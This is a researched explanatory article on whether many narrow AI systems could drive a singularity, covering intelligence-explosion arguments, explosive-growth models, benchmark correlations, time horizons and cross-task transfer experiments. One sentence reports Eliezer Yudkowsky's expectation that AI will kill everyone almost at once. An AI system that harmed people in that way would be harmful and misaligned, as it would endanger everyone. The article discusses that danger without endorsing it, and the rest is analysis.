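# How task-specific AI systems are linked, and what a singularity without general AI would look like

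## What is task-specific AI, and what is meant by a singularity?

Task-specific artificial intelligence, also called narrow AI, is software that does one kind of work, such as playing chess or predicting the shape of a protein, and is hard to adapt to other work. A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical advances speed up further advances, and progress accelerates out of control. Most writers on the singularity assume it would involve a machine whose abilities are at least as broad as a person's. Whether many task-specific systems could produce the same acceleration depends on how much an improvement at one task leads to improvements at others.

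### Tasks and narrowness

A task is a unit of work with its own standard of success, such as winning a game, matching a measured structure, or rendering a contract correctly in French. Economists use the word similarly. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats output as the joint product of many tasks, each performed by people until it is automated and then by capital. Translating a contract can count as one task or as a dozen smaller ones, so how broad a system looks depends on how finely the work is divided.

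Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines narrow AI as AI for "a specific task or family of tasks", and gives chess programs and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold as examples. The essay places its categories on continuous spectra. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, is near the narrow end because, as Hutter (2012) notes in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, it could only play chess. AlphaFold also performs a single operation, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, but it works on proteins from every kind of organism and is useful for both designing drugs and studying evolution. Current language models are general-purpose. Developers train them on broad data, and users can then apply them to contracts, computer programs or proofs with little or no further training. However, their ability is uneven across tasks that people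 find similarly hard, a pattern known as jaggedness.

A narrow AI system can still be highly capable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade systems separately by performance and by generality, so a system can rank very high on one scale and very low on the other. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* traces a similar distinction to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that a narrow system may match or beat people at its particular function. It is also not obvious that people set the standard for generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialise and aim for superhuman performance.

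In December 2026 the strongest AI systems are general-purpose models, which work as agents on software, mathematics and scientific research. The case where all AI is task-specific is still worth reasoning about, because some researchers favour specialised systems and some policy proposals would promote them. Also, anyone who forecasts AI progress as many separate advances has to assume something about how those advances are linked.

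### An explosion of intelligence and an explosion of output

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The cycle requires only the ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machine-designers would sustain it just as well, but would not by itself leave people behind at medicine or law.

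The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a different route in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would take place in that time. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) counts Solomonoff's model among the early ones of this kind and notes that Good's paper contained no such model.

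In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, and notes that people use the word "singularity" in several senses. In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers prefers a moderate sense, which is Good's recursive loop, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Hutter reserves the word for infinite change in finite time, so a rise to intelligence far beyond the human level could be a singularity for Chalmers but only an explosion for Hutter.

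Economists ask about output. In what Aghion and colleagues call a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on any given date; in a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity in finite time. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, adopt the same labels. A single equation shows how a Type II explosion can arise. Let A be the level of technology, and let

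dA/dt = A^(1+ε)

so that the growth rate of A is A^ε. If ε is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If ε is negative, each advance makes the next proportional gain harder (diminishing returns) and growth slows. If ε is positive, the solution is

A(t) = (A₀^(−ε) − εt)^(−1/ε)

where A₀ is the starting level, and A passes every finite value before the date 1/(εA₀^ε). With A₀ = 1 and ε = 1, A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99.

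The infinity in the equation means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, and Chalmers agrees that they impose limits.

Output can explode without an explosion of intelligence. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which output becomes infinite in finite time although machines perform only part of the work and no machine redesigns itself. The proof in their chapter contained an error. The economist Philip Trammell found it and supplied a correct proof, and Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, has since posted another, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. In another example from the chapter, an AI's cognitive ability explodes, but the direct effect on output may be modest because production also needs physical tasks. Output explodes only if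 the two kinds of task are linked, so that the new intelligence also speeds up innovation in the physical tasks.

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to overwhelming, and the term also refers to the speed of that change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level general AI to superintelligence, which is of little use if no system is general. Other measures suit that case better. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. The researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra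 asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would bring in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics. A takeoff may not show up in output at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disputes Christiano's account, expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone almost at once.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers first argues in terms of intelligence that there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI far beyond that. The last step depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that growth assumptions of this sort are undersupported. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepts that the success of his argument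 may depend largely on the thesis, and regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

Many people deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers restates the argument without relying on that concept. His restatement requires a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that if one system has more G than another, its ability to build further systems with G is greater by at least the same proportion. It also requires that people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and that there is "a correlated cognitive capacity H that we care about", such that a large enough rise in G always produces some small rise in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability.

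G grows like compound interest. Suppose people build a system with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. Because the ability to create G rises at least in proportion to G, that system can build a successor with at least δ times its own G. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations.

The condition linking H to G is much weaker, and Chalmers calls it loose tracking. For any level of H, there must be a level of G above which every system of the relevant type exceeds that level of H. H can grow much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, H still explodes, but the process takes 73 generations instead of 49.

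"Correlated" is a slightly misleading word for loose tracking, which is a guarantee about systems that nobody has built yet, at levels of G that nobody has observed. A researcher who finds that models with high programming scores also score well in chemistry has only measured a tendency among existing systems.

Without that guarantee, the conclusion about H fails, because self-amplification alone implies an explosion only in G. For example, programming ability (G) might double with every generation of systems, while skill at predicting some property of proteins (H) depends on laboratory measurements that better programming cannot supply. G would then climb indefinitely, but H would stop improving when the measurements ran out. Chalmers lists such cases as "correlation obstacles" and calls the extent of the correlations a "substantive open question", though he suspects that enough of them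 hold to make any explosion an interesting one. The article supports that suspicion with plausible examples but no measurements of the correlations.

Some capacities have a ceiling, so they cannot explode whatever happens to G. Hutter gives chess as an example. Suppose perfect play counts as skill 1 and a program's skill at time t is t. Its skill approaches 1 as t approaches 1 and can rise no further. If we rescale skill I as 1/(1 − I), the same program's score goes to infinity, although it plays exactly the same moves. Claims that ability at a single task will explode therefore need a meaningful scale, such as money earned or diseases cured.

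Hutter also remarks, fairly, that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. But Hutter's summary of the argument assumes that something like intelligence exists, and reasons from an explosion of the capacities correlated with it to an explosion of intelligence itself. Chalmers's own restated argument goes from one self-amplifying capacity to other capacities, and never relies on intelligence. This difference is important for narrow systems because an argument about capacities can apply to a machine that has only one or two of them. Hutter's main complaint, that the argument leaves open what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like, applies to both versions.

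Chalmers also says the argument can work when G and H are only weakly correlated. A system with G need not have H itself, as long as it can create other systems that do. A programming system that knows no chemistry might still write a better chemistry system. If all AI is task-specific, the argument depends almost entirely on this version, because the programming system has no chemistry of its own to improve. In principle, the process could start with a system far below human level overall, if it could improve itself or design improved successors, though Chalmers thinks it "not obvious" that such systems will exist. He says that if designers deliberately restrict an AI's capacities, any explosion would be "correspondingly limited". He thinks such AI might be a useful first step, but expects the restriction to be unstable in the long run, because people will probably eventually build systems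 with capacities like their own.

### Three kinds of link between tasks

Two tasks can improve together for different reasons, and the reason determines what a sudden advance on one of them means for the other.

In a common-cause link, both tasks draw on the same chips, methods, data or money. Faster chips, for instance, let a chess engine search more positions and a protein predictor train on more examples. A leap in chess is therefore a sign of progress in protein prediction only if it came from the shared source. A trick that works only in chess won't improve the protein predictor, however closely the two have improved together in the past. For the same reason, a common cause can support Chalmers's argument only if the growing capacity improves the shared source itself, for example by designing better chips.

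A transfer link exists when training a system on one task also makes it better at another, as when a language model trained on programming becomes better at logic puzzles. A sudden improvement from training on the first task then improves performance on the second without separate effort, but only within that model. Transfer matters a great deal for general-purpose models, but a strictly task-specific system has little to transfer to beyond a few closely related tasks.

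In a tool link, people use the output of one system to build or improve another. For example, engineers can use a program that writes code to speed up their work on the software that trains a translation system. When the coding program improves, the translation system improves only after its builders have put the better program to use, and the size of the gain depends on how much of their work is coding. If their main problem is a shortage of translated texts, faster coding will help little.

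Tool links can also form a circle, in which a coding system helps to design chips and the chips help to train a better coding system. That would be Good's loop spread over several machines, and none of them would need to be general. But most tools in history have sped up work without starting an explosion. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a split among observers of AI research. Some see researchers' use of AI as the early stages of the feedback loop, while others compare it to the replacement of machine code by modern programming languages. Both groups are looking at tool links, but they disagree about whether each round of better tools will make the next round come faster.

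## Do AI systems' scores on different tasks rise together?

Most of the evidence about links between tasks comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. Researchers test many AI models on the same benchmarks, and the models that do well on one usually do well on the others. The reason is much harder to determine, because shared chips, data and money would produce nearly the same pattern of scores as transfer from one task to another.

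A correlation coefficient measures how closely models' scores on two benchmarks rise and fall together. It is 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if a model's score on one benchmark doesn't help predict its score on the other, and negative if models that are strong on one tend to be weak on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it still works when scores on one benchmark level off near 100 per cent.

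Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations among 15 benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (One sentence on Epoch AI's data page reverses the two figures, but the page's summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give the higher figure for benchmarks in the same category.) A model's coding score therefore predicts its mathematics score almost as well as it predicts its score on another coding benchmark.

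Epoch gives two reasons for caution. The first is that some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models will reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time, though the median over many pairs is steadier than any single pair. The second is that the correlation depends on which models are in the sample, and taking the median doesn't fix this. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from test to test.

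### One factor or several?

A table with 38 benchmarks contains 703 correlations, so researchers summarize them using principal component analysis or factor analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted average of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, then finds further averages, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Factor analysis is similar, but it separates what the benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each, including measurement error. If one component or factor accounts for most of the variation, researchers call it a general factor. The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

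A large first component follows directly from high correlations. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the variation. Five unrelated benchmarks give 20 per cent, and five benchmarks that correlate at 0.8 give 84 per cent. A headline such as "one factor explains 84 per cent" therefore restates the correlations and adds no independent evidence for a single underlying ability.

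Early studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one. The *ADELE technical blog* describes these results as conflicting. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues reduced many benchmark scores to a few components, which they used to predict how models would do on new tasks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component in that work, like the dominant factors in the other two studies, is largely a proxy for model size.

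*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure for a general factor. The main analysis covers 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with a typical 40 to 60 per cent for people.

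The "fall" in the title comes from comparing two groups of seven models. The first component accounts for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among models from April to September 2024. Krakauer thinks the share fell because developers began to specialise. A later figure of 64 per cent rests on four models and four benchmarks, which is too few to test. Even the drop from 92 to 77 is uncertain, because the first group spans about a year and the second about six months. The first group therefore contains more general improvement over time, which alone would raise its share.

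Krakauer also reports that once the first component is removed, the remaining scores mostly correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. The arithmetic almost guarantees this result, whether or not there is the trade-off between skills that Krakauer infers from it. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, each model's remaining scores must sum to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The pattern among the pairs is more informative: scores on competition mathematics still rise with those on graduate science, and scores on school arithmetic with those on short programs.

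In the same paper, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test, have a correlation of only 0.04. MMLU-Pro is not among the five core benchmarks, so this doesn't contradict the 90 per cent figure, but it does show how much that figure depends on the choice of tests. With MMLU-Pro included, only nine models have complete scores, and the first component's share drops to 62 per cent. Krakauer suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. However, the models with MMLU-Pro scores may mostly be recent ones that score near the top of HumanEval, which would leave little variation to correlate.

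Larger samples also yield a general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. They did not adjust for the models' age or size. They also gave up to ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns. Scores on this test were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). This is weak evidence because so few models were tested, but it suggests that standard benchmarks agree partly because they are similar to one another.

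The two biggest studies use a public leaderboard of open models, which allows a direct look at the role of size. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model in which every answer depends on a general ability and on one ability specific to the benchmark. The data covered over 4,000 entries and six benchmarks, although many entries are modified copies of a few base models. A tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, went with a rise of 1.05 units in the general ability, a rise of 0.52 in the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, and changes between −0.08 and 0.13 in the other five specific abilities. Size therefore seems to raise scores on most benchmarks through the general ability. By contrast, models trained to follow instructions did much better on the ability specific to the instruction-following benchmark and worse on the one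 specific to reasoning about short stories, though the second estimate was much less stable.

Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 small tasks from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, ranging from 0.11 for sports knowledge and a logic puzzle about liars to 0.93 for two tasks about reading attributes off a list. Adjusting for parameter count lowered the average to 0.48. A standard factor model gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks share. Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, gave three substantial factors, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns credits the inclusion of size with removing the dominant factor. However, the version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14), so the curve seems to explain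 most of the change. The number of factors therefore depends partly on how the analyst models the scores.

### A single capability score

If one factor dominates, a single number can describe each model fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a number, and Epoch publishes a rescaled and updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

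score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect their tests.

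The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, a year of progress would raise a model's score from 50 to 63 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50 to 84 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 3. Unequal gains on two benchmarks are therefore compatible with a single underlying capability.

The formula assumes that single capability from the start, so a good fit shows only that the assumption is useful for prediction. Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture what a model can do. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on average. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's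 Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern with a principal component analysis. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it have positive weights. Models score high on the second component, which is only borderline significant, if they are good at multi-step computer work but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, which explains the name "Claudiness".

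The essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can raise only that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve all the abilities at once. In the terms used earlier, the deep world has many transfer links, while money is the common cause in the contingent world. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It treats developers' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, although that spending could also be producing wide transfer.

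A forecaster would expect different results in the two worlds if developers stopped paying for work on mathematics and spent all their money on coding. Mathematics scores would keep rising in the deep world but stall in the contingent one.

### Correlation from a shared trend

A high correlation can arise without any transfer. Suppose two benchmarks have nothing in common except that newer models do better on both. Across the models in the sample, this shared trend has a standard deviation of 20 points, and each benchmark has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of each score is then 20² + 10² = 500, of which the trend contributes 20² = 400. The correlation is 400/500 = 0.8, slightly above Epoch's median for benchmarks in the same category.

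Adjusting for release date would remove the correlation in this example, but it does not in real data. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and correlated what was left, to test whether a model that scores higher than expected for its release date in mathematics also does so in coding. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation on each benchmark. After the adjustment, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variation.

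So something besides the models' dates links their scores, but it need not be transfer. Suppose that developers in the example also have different budgets, and that a larger budget raises both scores equally, adding variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each developer buys mathematics data and coding data separately, and neither helps with the other task. The shared variance is now 500 out of 600, for a correlation of 0.83. Removing the effect of date leaves 100 out of 200, or 0.5. The example includes no transfer, yet this correlation is close to the 0.48 that Kearns found after adjusting for parameter count.

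None of these studies adjusts for training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, though doing so would come closer to removing the effect of budgets. Kearns and Hardy and colleagues adjust for parameter count, which leaves out how much data a model trained on, and Krakauer adjusts only for date. Even adjusting for compute would not account for some developers having better data or more skilled staff.

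Adjustments can also remove real transfer. Suppose that models improved at mathematics between 2023 and 2025 because developers trained them on more and more code. That transfer would appear as a rise over time, so adjusting for date would remove it. The figures of 0.71 and 0.48 are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on the strength of transfer. To measure transfer, researchers have to train a model on one task and test it on another.

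Correlations are still useful for some predictions. If a new general-purpose model has an excellent coding score, it will probably be good at mathematics too, whatever the reason the two are correlated. But forecasters can't reliably use the same correlation to predict the effects of a breakthrough in coding alone.

### Systems that developers build separately

All of these samples consist of general-purpose language models and their variants. They exclude systems such as chess engines and protein predictors, which could not take most of the tests. If such systems were included, the general factor would disappear. Suppose there are ten narrow systems and ten benchmarks, and each system scores 90 on its own benchmark and 0 on the others. Any two benchmarks would then have a correlation of −1/9. The correlation would be the same even if all ten systems improved at exactly the same rate, because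 a correlation across systems measures how broad each system is.

For narrow systems, the question is whether different fields advance together, such as whether the best chess program and the best protein predictor improve in the same years. When each task had its own system, even similar fields could advance many years apart. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, until 2016. Programs for both games benefited from faster chips throughout those 19 years, but Deep Blue's combination of very fast search and hand-written rules for judging positions did not carry over to Go, which needed a different method.

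General-purpose models brought many tasks under one training process, but progress still varies from task to task. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities emerge only when models reach a certain size, which would make them hard to predict from smaller models. Later researchers found that how suddenly these abilities appear depends partly on how the answers are scored. Even so, scores on a single task can follow the general trend quite loosely. In Kearns's data, parameter count accounts for 52 per cent of the variation on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12 per cent on the puzzle about liars. Scores also rose at different rates in Krakauer's sample, by 9 points a year on general knowledge and 34 points a year on competition mathematics.

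### Time horizons in different fields

Percentage scores are hard to compare across fields, because a one-point gain may mean much more on one benchmark than on another. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses a common measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore indicates how difficult the work is, and the model itself may finish much faster.

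METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this measure to existing benchmarks in several fields. Software, competition mathematics and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put that field about two years behind, which is about how long a fiftyfold increase takes at one doubling every four months. Self-driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. The measure didn't work for questions about videos, because longer videos were hardly any harder for the models.

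Time horizons differ enormously between fields, but they are growing at similar rates, except in self-driving. METR considers the individual results noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no timed human attempts, and METR sometimes had to estimate a horizon from one overall score. It also warns that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect quick progress. The benchmarks mostly don't test the key skills of managers and nurses.

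More recent measurements focus on software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the horizon on METR's updated set of tasks doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023. Estimates for single models are very uncertain. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from under 2 hours to over 20. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It still relies on the 2025 comparison for other fields, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

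Similar doubling times may also reflect different rates of improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In 2025 the horizons for computer use were around the low end of that range. If the same curve holds outside software, some of their growth took little improvement in ability, and it would slow down as the tasks got longer.

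Parallel growth is also weak evidence of a link. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates will correlate almost perfectly over time, even if nothing connects them. Stronger evidence would be one field suddenly speeding up and others following. Krakauer's general score rises faster from mid-2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. But that was one new method used in general-purpose models, and the gains may have been larger in mathematics and science than in general knowledge.

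Self-driving is the only field in METR's comparison where the data come from a separately built, task-specific system, Tesla's driving software, and it improved the most slowly. Slower progress would be expected if general-purpose models share gains that separate systems miss. But this is a single case, and METR had to use a different method for it. Driving also takes place in the physical world, where data are expensive and mistakes are dangerous, which could also explain the slower progress.

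## Does training on one task improve performance on others?

Training a general-purpose model on one task often makes it better at others, but the gains are uneven, and it gets worse at some tasks. Several groups have measured this since 2025, mostly by giving a model extra training in mathematics or programming and comparing its scores on many tasks before and after. In most of their results, mathematics training improves a model's programming. It helps much less reliably with law, medicine, following instructions or using software tools.

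### How training on one task reaches another

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, and a general-purpose model uses largely the same parameters for every task. Training on task A nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error on A. Let L_A and L_B be the errors on tasks A and B, and let η be the size of the nudge. To a first approximation, one training step on A changes the error on B by

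ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

where ∇L_A lists how steeply the error on A rises with each parameter, and ∇L_B does the same for B. If the two lists mostly agree, their product is positive and the error on B falls, which is transfer. If they mostly disagree, the error on B rises, which is negative transfer. Two systems that developers build separately share no parameters, so training one leaves the other exactly as it was.

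How far the lists agree depends on the network's internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode its input. Keeping track of what a variable stands for is useful in both algebra and programming. If a model uses the same representation for both, improving that representation for algebra also improves it for programming.

Shared representations come mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including textbooks, code and conversations. Developers then train the model on narrower material, usually by one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, often written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

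### Experiments with mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning raised its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 60.4 to 87.8 per cent. Although the training problems were all mathematical, its scores also rose in programming, from 29.7 to 40.6, and in graduate-level science, from 42.6 to 57.7. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions raised the MATH500 score almost as much, to 85.0, but lowered the programming score to 21.9 and the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3.

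Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's representations. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already produces, so it should move the representations less. Their measurements support this only in part. On tests that need little reasoning, the representations moved by 36.9 units under reinforcement learning, and by 38.2 and 113.7 units under two versions of supervised fine-tuning. But the version that moved them by 38.2 units lost the most. Its average score on those tests fell from 45.7 to 21.1, while the other version's fell to 29.0. By this measure, at least, a model can forget a lot even when its representations move little.

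In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 48,000 problems from the same collection to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the models' scores before and after training, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
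| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage, asked as a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Mathematics training improved planning and harmed tool use in Qwen, but it had the opposite effects in Gemma, so the training problems alone do not determine what transfers. Gemma gained only 2 points in mathematics, so it had little improvement to transfer. It had also already been trained as an assistant, while Qwen had not. A model without that training can score higher just by learning to answer in the expected form, which may explain much of Qwen's gain on CoQA.

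Measured gains also depend on how researchers prompt and mark a model. Huan and colleagues scored the original Qwen model at 10.7 per cent on the planning test, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored it at 54.3. Both groups scored their trained versions at about 66, so the gain was about 55 points in the first study and 12 in the second. Instruction-following scores rose by 0.8 points in the first study and fell by 6.6 in the second.

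Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found less transfer. They compared 18 published models with the versions those models had started from, before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.87 points in the fields covered by the training and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their own fields. (Eight of the 18, including two that improved elsewhere, got worse in the very fields they had trained on, so some of the training had simply not worked.)

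Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems each: one on mathematics, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 across everything else. It improved at code but got worse on a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over only between tasks that call for similar reasoning.

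The starting model made that result more likely. It had already learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and may have had little general skill left to gain. When they repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

### Which tasks benefit

Some tasks benefit more than others from training in a different domain. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved with training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved mainly when the models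 trained on those tasks. In mathematics and programming, harder benchmarks gained much less from training in other domains than easy ones did.

They suggest that pretraining explains the pattern. Pretraining had exposed the models to a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so further training of any kind could bring out abilities they already had. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment did not vary the pretraining, but a later result fits it well.

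In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another practised only open-ended conversation, and a second model scored its replies without seeing a correct answer. The mathematics copy's score on MATH500 rose from 71.6 to 79.8 per cent, and the conversation copy's rose to 79.2. Both gained about 24 points at writing short programs. Since practising conversation improved mathematics about as much as practising mathematics did, most of the gain probably didn't come from mathematical knowledge in the new problems, though Yin and colleagues point out that the scoring model may favour correct reasoning. The choice of training task made more difference to conversation. The copy that practised it won 79.4 per cent of comparisons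 with an older GPT-4 model, against 64.2 per cent for the mathematics copy.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also gave models 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Mathematics training raised the Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt from 16 to 33 per cent. But the original model solved 27 of the problems at least once, and the trained one only 25. Training had made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. The range did widen on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, where the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

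If transfer mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, it depends on how broad that pretraining was. A system trained from scratch on chess has no knowledge of chemistry for further training to bring out.

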